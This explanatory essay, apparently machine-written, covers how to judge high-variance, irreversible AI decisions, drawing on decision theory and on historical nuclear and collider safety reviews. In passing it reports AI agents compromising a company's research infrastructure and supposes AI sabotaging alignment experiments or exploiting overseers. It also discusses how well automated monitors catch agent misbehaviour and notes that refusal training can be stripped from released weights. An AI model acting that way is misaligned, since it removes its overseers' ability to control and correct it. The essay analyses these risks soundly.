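# How to evaluate high-variance, irreversible decisions in AI development

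## What makes a decision high-variance and irreversible

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can reverse some decisions but not others. If a company updates its chatbot and the new version flatters users or gives them false answers, engineers can restore the old version the next day. This stops the harm, apart from whatever people did on bad advice in the meantime. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are learned in training and determine how it responds, anyone can download and run the model. If researchers discover a week later that it gives useful help with making a biological weapon, the company can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

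Publishing a model's weights could turn out very well or very badly, and nobody could reverse it. The same may be true of handing AI research over to AI systems, or of building a system more capable than the people who supervise it. People evaluating such decisions can draw on the economics of investment and the history of earlier technologies. Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

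### Variance, ruin and degrees of irreversibility

A high-variance decision has possible outcomes that lie far apart, from very good to very bad. To compare such decisions, analysts usually start from the expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around that figure. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and value *vᵢ*, then

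expected value: E = Σ *pᵢvᵢ*

variance: V = Σ *pᵢ*(*vᵢ* − E)²

Two gambles can have the same expected value and variance but very different worst outcomes. One pays 1,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The other pays 20 with a probability of 99% and loses 980 with a probability of 1%. Both have an expected value of 10 and a variance of 9,900. Someone who owns only 980 would hardly treat them as equal, because the first carries no risk of loss, while the second has a 1% chance of taking everything they own.

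The worst outcome in the range is ruin, after which no further decisions or gains are possible. Examples include human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Ruin for a company, such as bankruptcy, is not ruin for everyone else, and a board that counts only the company's possible losses will accept gambles that the public would refuse.

Using these terms does not mean judging a decision by its outcome. Driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver doesn't crash, and a careful surgeon can still lose a patient.

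A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take so much time or so many resources that it isn't a realistic option. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on what resources undoing the decision would require, how long it would take and who would have to do it. A company can restore an old chatbot in an afternoon. A hospital that lets its radiologists go could train new ones, but only over many years. Published weights are hard to withdraw because thousands of strangers would each have to delete their copies, and no one could check that they had. An irreversible decision is not always high-variance. Releasing the weights of a small translation model is as irreversible as releasing those of the most capable model in the world, but the range of plausible outcomes is much narrower.

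Irreversibility is a reason to delay a decision when people might learn something in the meantime that would change their minds. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value. A critic can object that every act is strictly irreversible, large changes more so than small ones, and that a rule against irreversible steps would have required people in 1780 to hold up the industrial revolution. This is a good argument against the rule but a weaker one against the concept, because irreversibility is no reason to delay when waiting would teach nothing. People in 1780 probably couldn't have learned much about factories by not building them. The fact that the result looks good today also doesn't settle whether caution would have been reasonable then.

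How much people learn in time to change course depends largely on local feedback, which is information from small, nearby, survivable trials that quickly reaches those who can act on it. When a company hosts a chatbot, users complain to the company, and it can shut the chatbot off. People who run downloaded weights don't report to anyone, and a publisher who did hear of a misuse could do little about it.

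### Going ahead wrongly and holding back wrongly

A decision-maker can err by going ahead with something bad or by forgoing something good. Institutions tend to notice the first error more readily because people can identify the victims of a harmful product but not the patients an unbuilt system would have cured.

Holding back is often the safer mistake because one can still launch later, but people can die while they wait. If a technology that would save a million lives a year arrives five years late, five million people die whom it would have saved. Whether the delay is irreversible depends on whether one counts the losses to those people or only the setback to civilisation, which still gets the technology eventually. People who disagree about the pace of AI may be disagreeing about whose losses to count before they disagree about any probability.

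An opportunity can also be lost permanently. A temporary ban can become entrenched in law and custom, while the people who knew how to build the technology retire. A mistaken decision to go ahead can have the same result if it causes a disaster. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that one catastrophic failure "could halt progress for decades", but gives no estimate of how likely that is. If the warning is right, even someone who cares only about the gains from AI has a reason to want safety work done first.

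Wrongly going ahead can end in ruin, which removes the people who could have corrected the mistake. A society that wrongly holds back can still change its mind, as long as it keeps the knowledge and freedom to do so. If it loses them, its members go on living, but it may forgo a future as large as the one that ruin would destroy.

### Publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights could lose any say over how the model is used. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and a later safety fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Publishing the weights also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model's internals, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and small firms can avoid depending on a supplier that might raise prices. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations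 for AI policy* mentions a letter that supports open-weight models for the sake of open science. The letter was led by NVIDIA, which sells the chips people use to run these models.

A developer can reverse the release of a model's weights only until the first outsider finishes downloading them, which for a popular model takes minutes or hours. Hardly any other decision in AI is so close to a single, irreversible act. The developer can delay the release by first offering the model only through its own servers, where it can still monitor for misuse and shut the model off.

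How much danger a release adds depends on what is already public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The report also gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, scored 1,424. Under the Elo formula used in chess, this 79-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 61% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 0.61.

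Arena votes therefore suggest that ordinary users already rate openly released models, which nobody can recall, not far behind the best. One more release of similar strength adds less risk than the first did. But a publisher can always make this comparison with the previous release, so a series of individually defensible decisions can lead to the release of very capable models without anyone having judged the series as a whole. Arena votes are also poor evidence of danger because they record which answers people liked. The gap in how much the models would help an attacker could be much wider or narrower.

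### Building a system more capable than its overseers

A developer that builds a system more capable than its own staff risks losing control of it. The people in charge would have to approve plans, code and experiments that they could not fully follow, and a system with different aims could exploit this. At worst, the loss of control would be permanent and ruinous. The same capability could also let the system find cures and materials that the best scientists would miss.

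Training an AI system is easy to undo at first. While the system is only on the developer's own machines, staff can stop the training run and delete the weights. They lose that option if the system copies itself elsewhere, or if so many people come to rely on it that no one will switch it off. There is no clear date when this happens, because training improves a system's abilities gradually and unevenly. For example, a system may become better than its overseers at finding security holes long before it becomes better than them at judging people.

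AI systems could still be shut down in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service on which it trained them and restored it under tighter restrictions. However, staff found out only after the fact, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The successful shutdown therefore gives only modest assurance that later systems could be shut down too.

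### Handing AI research to AI systems

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, handing AI research over to AI systems might bring both the benefits of AI and dangerous capabilities much sooner, and nobody yet knows whether safety research would keep up. AI systems might also sabotage experiments on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what its developers intend. A flaw could then pass from one generation to the next, since the flawed system would help build and test its successor. OpenAI instead stresses the possibility that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and defences. But it concedes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people.

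On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development it had handed over to Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 (collaboration under close human direction), and none had reached AL5.

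These figures are self-reported to an unusual degree. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday; before June, the agents' total was below the human total. However, running time doesn't measure results. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least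 one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that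 human researchers were still in control, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

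Employees who used the strongest internal model told METR they thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, which is hard to reconcile with progress at 1.9 times the old pace. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, overall progress may speed up by much less, because the slow parts of a process limit the whole (Amdahl's law). If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would run about 1.8 times as fast, since 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

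Human code review is one of the slow steps at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in a hurry therefore has most to gain by automating the step at which humans exercise control. Anthropic has already automated some of this checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion decisions in a month. A second system picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to humans. We would see such numbers if the agents seldom misbehaved, but also if the monitors missed a good deal of misbehavior.

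A company can hand its research over to AI without deciding to do so on any particular day. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit that fits this case. A person opts when she faces a momentous change and takes it up as her own, and drifts when she enters a new life through inertia or procedural momentum. Ji grants that a life one has drifted into may turn out well. The paper is about individuals guided by AI systems, but a laboratory can drift in the same way. For example, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

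A company that hands work over to AI in small steps could reverse any one of them quickly. It can undo the whole change only while enough people can still do and judge the work without AI, and while it can tolerate falling behind rivals that continue. The total risk is also easy to miss because no single step looks alarming. If each of fifty steps carried an independent 1% chance of irreparable harm, the chance of such harm over the whole series would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

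### Depending on AI, and giving it up for good

Banks, courts and ministries may come to depend on AI without any laboratory deciding that they should. They gain output and speed, but they could lose the ability to do the work themselves, and with it the ability to notice when the AI does it badly. Reversing this dependence takes about as long as training a generation of staff, and it becomes harder as experienced people leave.

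Early signs come from Anthropic's own workforce and customers. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior technical hiring at the company dropped from 27% to 9%. Anthropic also interviewed 58 customers. About two-thirds of them had cut hiring because of AI, while ten had hired more, according to a Japanese account, Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026). At one law firm, junior lawyers lost practice in drafting once AI wrote some of the first drafts, so the firm had juniors and seniors correct the AI's drafts together. Partners saw the loss within their own office while they still knew how to teach drafting. But if a whole profession cut its junior hiring at the same time, it might notice the loss only when the seniors retired. The study illustrates this mechanism but cannot measure its extent, because 58 customers of one company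 don't represent the economy.

Permanently halting AI development would forgo whatever cures, wealth and knowledge more capable systems could bring, in exchange for avoiding the ruin they could cause. The halt would be legally easy to reverse, since a parliament can repeal earlier laws, but reversal would become harder in practice as skills faded, chip factories turned to other products and the agencies enforcing the ban acquired an interest in keeping it. Every government able to build such systems would also have to keep renewing the decision year after year, and one defection could end the halt.

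Few proposals go that far. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a temporary pause or slowdown, with a mechanism for laboratories in several countries to verify that the others had stopped too. According to The Next Web, the company set this condition because a laboratory that paused alone would only change who leads. The argument is no weaker for suiting a company that wants to stay in the lead. It implies that, unless rivals follow, a developer that holds back may give up much more in gains than it removes in risk.

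### What an evaluation has to settle

Before making any of these choices, someone has to estimate how likely disaster is, with no past cases of AI causing human extinction to draw on. They then have to weigh that risk against the expected benefit. A 1% chance of ruin may be intolerable for a better chatbot but seem more acceptable to people who expect the system to end most disease. People will also disagree about how much a larger benefit is worth to those who already live well.

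Waiting needs the same scrutiny as going ahead. A developer that offers hosted access for six months before publishing a model's weights might learn a great deal about how people misuse it, but might learn almost nothing if nobody runs the model during that time. In either case, patients and customers go without the benefits of release, and a less careful competitor may release first.

It also has to be clear who decides. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed towards self-improving AI must depend on informed democratic choices. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. In autumn 2026, the companies were still setting their own pace and choosing which evidence about that pace the public could see.

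## Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from how many burned down in earlier years. Analysts have no such record for an unprecedented disaster such as human extinction, so they have to work out what would have to happen to cause one and whether that is possible. Physicists have done this most thoroughly, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. Although they had well-tested theories to work from, some of their arguments had gaps.

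### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a few theorists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work, and Edward Teller raised the possibility that it could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the surrounding air enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. If fusing nitrogen released enough energy to heat the next layer to the same temperature, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later account of his reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind.

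Physicists worked on the question well before the first test. According to a transcript quoted by undefined314, a Physics Forums user, Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and that Konopinski's work settled it. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but the public record contains only a reference to it.

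The calculation that people usually cite, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, after the Trinity test of July 1945. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the test as going ahead despite the doubts in this report, which did not yet exist. The scientists at Trinity had some earlier version of the argument, but it is hard to say how much weaker it was. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions at the time of Trinity had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

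The 1946 report compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Fusion products share their energy with the surrounding electrons, and fast electrons give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report deliberately exaggerates the danger by assuming that nuclei react whenever they touch.

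Even on that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at a little over 10 million electronvolts. That is a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, several thousand times that at the centre of the Sun.

A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but no bomb could have brought enough air to that temperature. In a small fireball, the fusion products would escape before passing on their energy. The report therefore considers a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, with about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating it to 10 million electronvolts would take the energy from completely fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by scattering light, which widens the margin further.

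The report's last paragraph, however, leaves open the possibility that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the sea would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the sea contains.

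None of this work yields a probability, but one figure became famous. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number, and asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did consider a risk of about that size the most he could accept. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Accepting that risk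 is also hard to reconcile with Compton's view that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of global catastrophe.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but it exploded with 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had left the reactions of one of them, lithium-7, out of their model. Lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

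Bravo's designers knew the relevant physics and knew that lives depended on their forecast. Deliberately exaggerating the danger would not have prevented their error, because it only helps with quantities already in the model. If the atmospheric ignition calculation had left out a reaction that multiplied the output of burning nitrogen by 1.9 to 3.75, the factor by which Bravo exceeded its forecast, the omission would have used up the safety factor of 1.6. It would still have done little to close the gap between one kilogram of fissioned material and a thousand tonnes. This second barrier made the case against ignition strong because it did not depend on knowing exactly how nitrogen reacts.

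### The collider reviews

In 1999, newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), one of them, Frank Wilczek, had inadvertently helped start the scare with a published letter about strangelets.

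A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. In the worst case, it would absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that this would require four conditions, all of which theory suggested were unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to absorb nuclei, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged, because a positive lump would repel nuclei, which are also positive.

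The physicists' evidence did not come from theory alone. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years, so similar collisions have already happened many times. Jaffe and colleagues applied this to the fear that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC. Dividing the planned collisions by the natural ones gives an upper limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

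The cosmic-ray argument is weaker for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates moves at high speed and may break up before it comes to rest. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so their products can be almost stationary. Nuclei as heavy as gold are also rare in cosmic rays, and nobody had measured how common they are at the relevant energies. A determined skeptic could therefore discount the lunar evidence by supposing that only gold-gold collisions make strangelets, and only at rest. A separate limit, based on the observed rate of exploding stars, fails if strangelets decay in space before a star can sweep them up but last long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues described these loopholes themselves, but replied that such assumptions don't make a dangerous strangelet more likely and that the theoretical arguments were sufficient without the cosmic-ray evidence.

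Kent criticized how the physicists had interpreted their limits on the risk. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, put the risk over RHIC's ten years below 2 × 10⁻⁸ and considered that safe. Kent multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive to find how many expected deaths they allowed. The second group's limit allows up to 120, and the most cautious limit in the first group's revised version, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

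The figure of 120 is not a forecast, because an upper limit only excludes larger risks. Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero. He was asking whether the limits alone gave enough reassurance, and they did not. The first group withdrew the phrase about a comfortable margin, but Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new authorisation based on the revised paper.

Kent later suggested how good physicists might have made this mistake. If an event happens *m* times on average, the chance that it never happens is e⁻ᵐ. On the group's original cautious assumptions, a near-certain disaster at RHIC would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over the Moon's lifetime, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A 1 in 10,000 risk at RHIC would imply only one such strangelet on average, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or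 37%. The Moon's existence is therefore overwhelming evidence against a likely disaster but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. The published version of Kent's paper mistakenly doubled the group's most conservative limit, which he corrected in 2015.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a deeper problem after RHIC had already been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so even if most planets were soon destroyed, the people on the remaining ones would look back on a long history without catastrophe. To get round this, they used the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a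 billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that this inference works only if catastrophes prevent habitable planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones, which is implausible for most of the proposed mechanisms.

By 2008 attention had moved to microscopic black holes that might be made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of 10³¹ complete LHC programmes since the universe began. They acknowledged the difference in speed and addressed it with three arguments. First, black holes that small should decay at once, according to a theory that nearly all physicists accept but no experiment has directly confirmed. Second, if they were stable, most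 would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have been stopping inside the Earth and the Sun for billions of years. Third, neutral ones could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and such stars still exist.

This is a better kind of argument than the earlier ones, since each layer covers the case where the previous one fails. However, four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's own theory division, so it was not an outside review. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimated probability.

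### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that matters for the decision has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers find the argument convincing and give it a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, they still think disaster unlikely, at one in a thousand. Then

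P(disaster) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would change almost nothing.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases. The paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz takes about 30 steps to reach its limit on the strangelet risk. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the limit itself.

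An argument can fail at three levels. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without knowing about radioactive heat. The theory may be right but the model incomplete, as at Castle Bravo. Or someone may miscalculate, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second part of the formula must then stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw could be no higher than 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a supporting argument. Many physicists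 would readily assume it, because a mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless doesn't create strangelets, and most imagined mechanisms for destroying the planet turn out to be impossible. The formula shows that the disagreement is about this number, but it can't settle which estimate is right. In the first example, lowering the risk given a flaw from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total from one in a million to two in a billion.

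Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that, by their reasoning, no one should drop a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so won't end the world. Nobody has proposed a way that dropping it could end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Even if their own argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, the 10% chance that it is right raises a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

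A second argument reduces the total if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in only one case in a million. The total in the example then drops to about two in a billion. Full independence is rare, though. Kent points out that the cosmic-ray limits rely on some of the same theory as the arguments they are supposed to back up. In an earlier paper on the same question, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he therefore recommended assigning one group to argue for safety and another to challenge that argument.

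### Estimates for AI

No one can do the equivalent of the nitrogen calculation for AI, because no known balance of gains and losses determines whether a system will escape its developers' control. There is also no natural record of AI systems comparable to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Developers test their models, but good behaviour in a test may not carry over to a more capable system.

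*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that unprecedented disasters differ from other risks only in degree, so estimates of their probability are not meaningless, as some people conclude. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so somebody has to decide using rough expert judgement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forms this judgement takes: surveys of experts, prediction markets, projections from computing power, and scenarios. Most of these forecasts concern when AI will match humans at most work, which is an easier question than whether it will then cause a catastrophe. Even so, rewording a survey question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten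 to fifteen years. A weather forecaster can look back at a thousand days given a 10% chance of rain and see how often it rained, but AI forecasting has no similar record of resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

Estimates of catastrophe vary at least as much. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and the median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-range questions. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. The questions differed somewhat, but that can hardly explain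 a range from under 0.4% to over 10%. Sarma and colleagues found in 2026 that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reached very different conclusions about risk.

The estimates could be inflated. People who think AI may be catastrophic are more likely to study the subject and to answer surveys about it. A detailed story of how things go wrong can also feel more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. And the flawed-argument formula lowers high estimates just as it raises low ones. If an argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed, the overall estimate is 47.5%.

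These estimates could also be too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) discusses the tendency to judge future dangers by the worst that has happened so far. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An estimate built from a list of scenarios gives the last group a probability of zero. The unexpectedly large yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test was in that group before the test took place.

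Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They expect this to correct both underestimates and overestimates of risk, since writing a scenario can bring a new danger to light, and pricing it may show that it depends on many unlikely steps. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 government exercise, they estimated their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. With no past disasters to check against, the underwriters would still be guessing, but their guesses would be explicit and open to challenge.

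Someone who has to decide now could average the estimates. If they trust two forecasters equally, and one estimates 0.4% and the other 20%, the average is 10.2%. Almost all of that comes from the higher estimate, just as the possible flaw accounted for most of the earlier sum. A sceptic could object that this lets the most alarmed forecaster largely determine the answer. That is a fair objection if the forecaster's argument is no better than anyone else's, but using 0.4% instead would require near-certainty that the higher estimate is wrong.

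Surveys have mostly covered the total risk of catastrophe, but even an agreed figure for that would not be enough for a particular decision. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the risk. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the risk both if it releases the model and if it doesn't. If these estimates were 10% and 9.9%, the release would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

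## How much risk of ruin a large gain can justify

Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is worth taking depends on what one stands to gain. Häggström describes a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. But if one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the same jump might be worth trying.

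### The break-even risk

Let U₀ be the value of the future if nobody ever takes a risky step, and U₁ its value if somebody takes the step and it succeeds. Ruin has a value of 0. If *p* is the probability of ruin, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − *p*)U₁, which beats never going ahead when

(1 − *p*)U₁ > U₀, or *p* < 1 − U₀/U₁

The expression on the right is the break-even risk. Passengers with 40 years to live have about 21 million minutes left. If they value every minute equally, five extra minutes justify a risk of about one in four million. The driver's 1% risk is about 42,000 times too high.

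Suppose a new AI system would make everyone ten times as rich if it worked. Someone who values the future in proportion to income would put U₁ at ten times U₀ and accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Someone else might think that life at today's incomes already has 80% of the greatest value it could ever have. For that person, success can raise the value from 80 to at most 100, so no gain justifies a risk above 1 − 80/100, or 20%. These two people could agree on every forecast about the system and still disagree about whether to launch it, because they have different value functions, the rules for converting incomes, years of life and other outcomes into a single measure of value.

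The formula overstates the justifiable risk if a disaster could be worse than ruin, for instance by leaving people alive under a permanent tyranny. If that would be as bad as success would be good, the tenfold gain justifies a risk of only 45%. U₀ also has to include everything that would happen without the step, such as ordinary economic growth and dangers from other sources. The formula compares going ahead with never going ahead, so it cannot show that going ahead today is better than waiting five years.

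### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated break-even risks for AI in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. A journal version followed in 2024, but the figures here come from the working paper, which contains two models.

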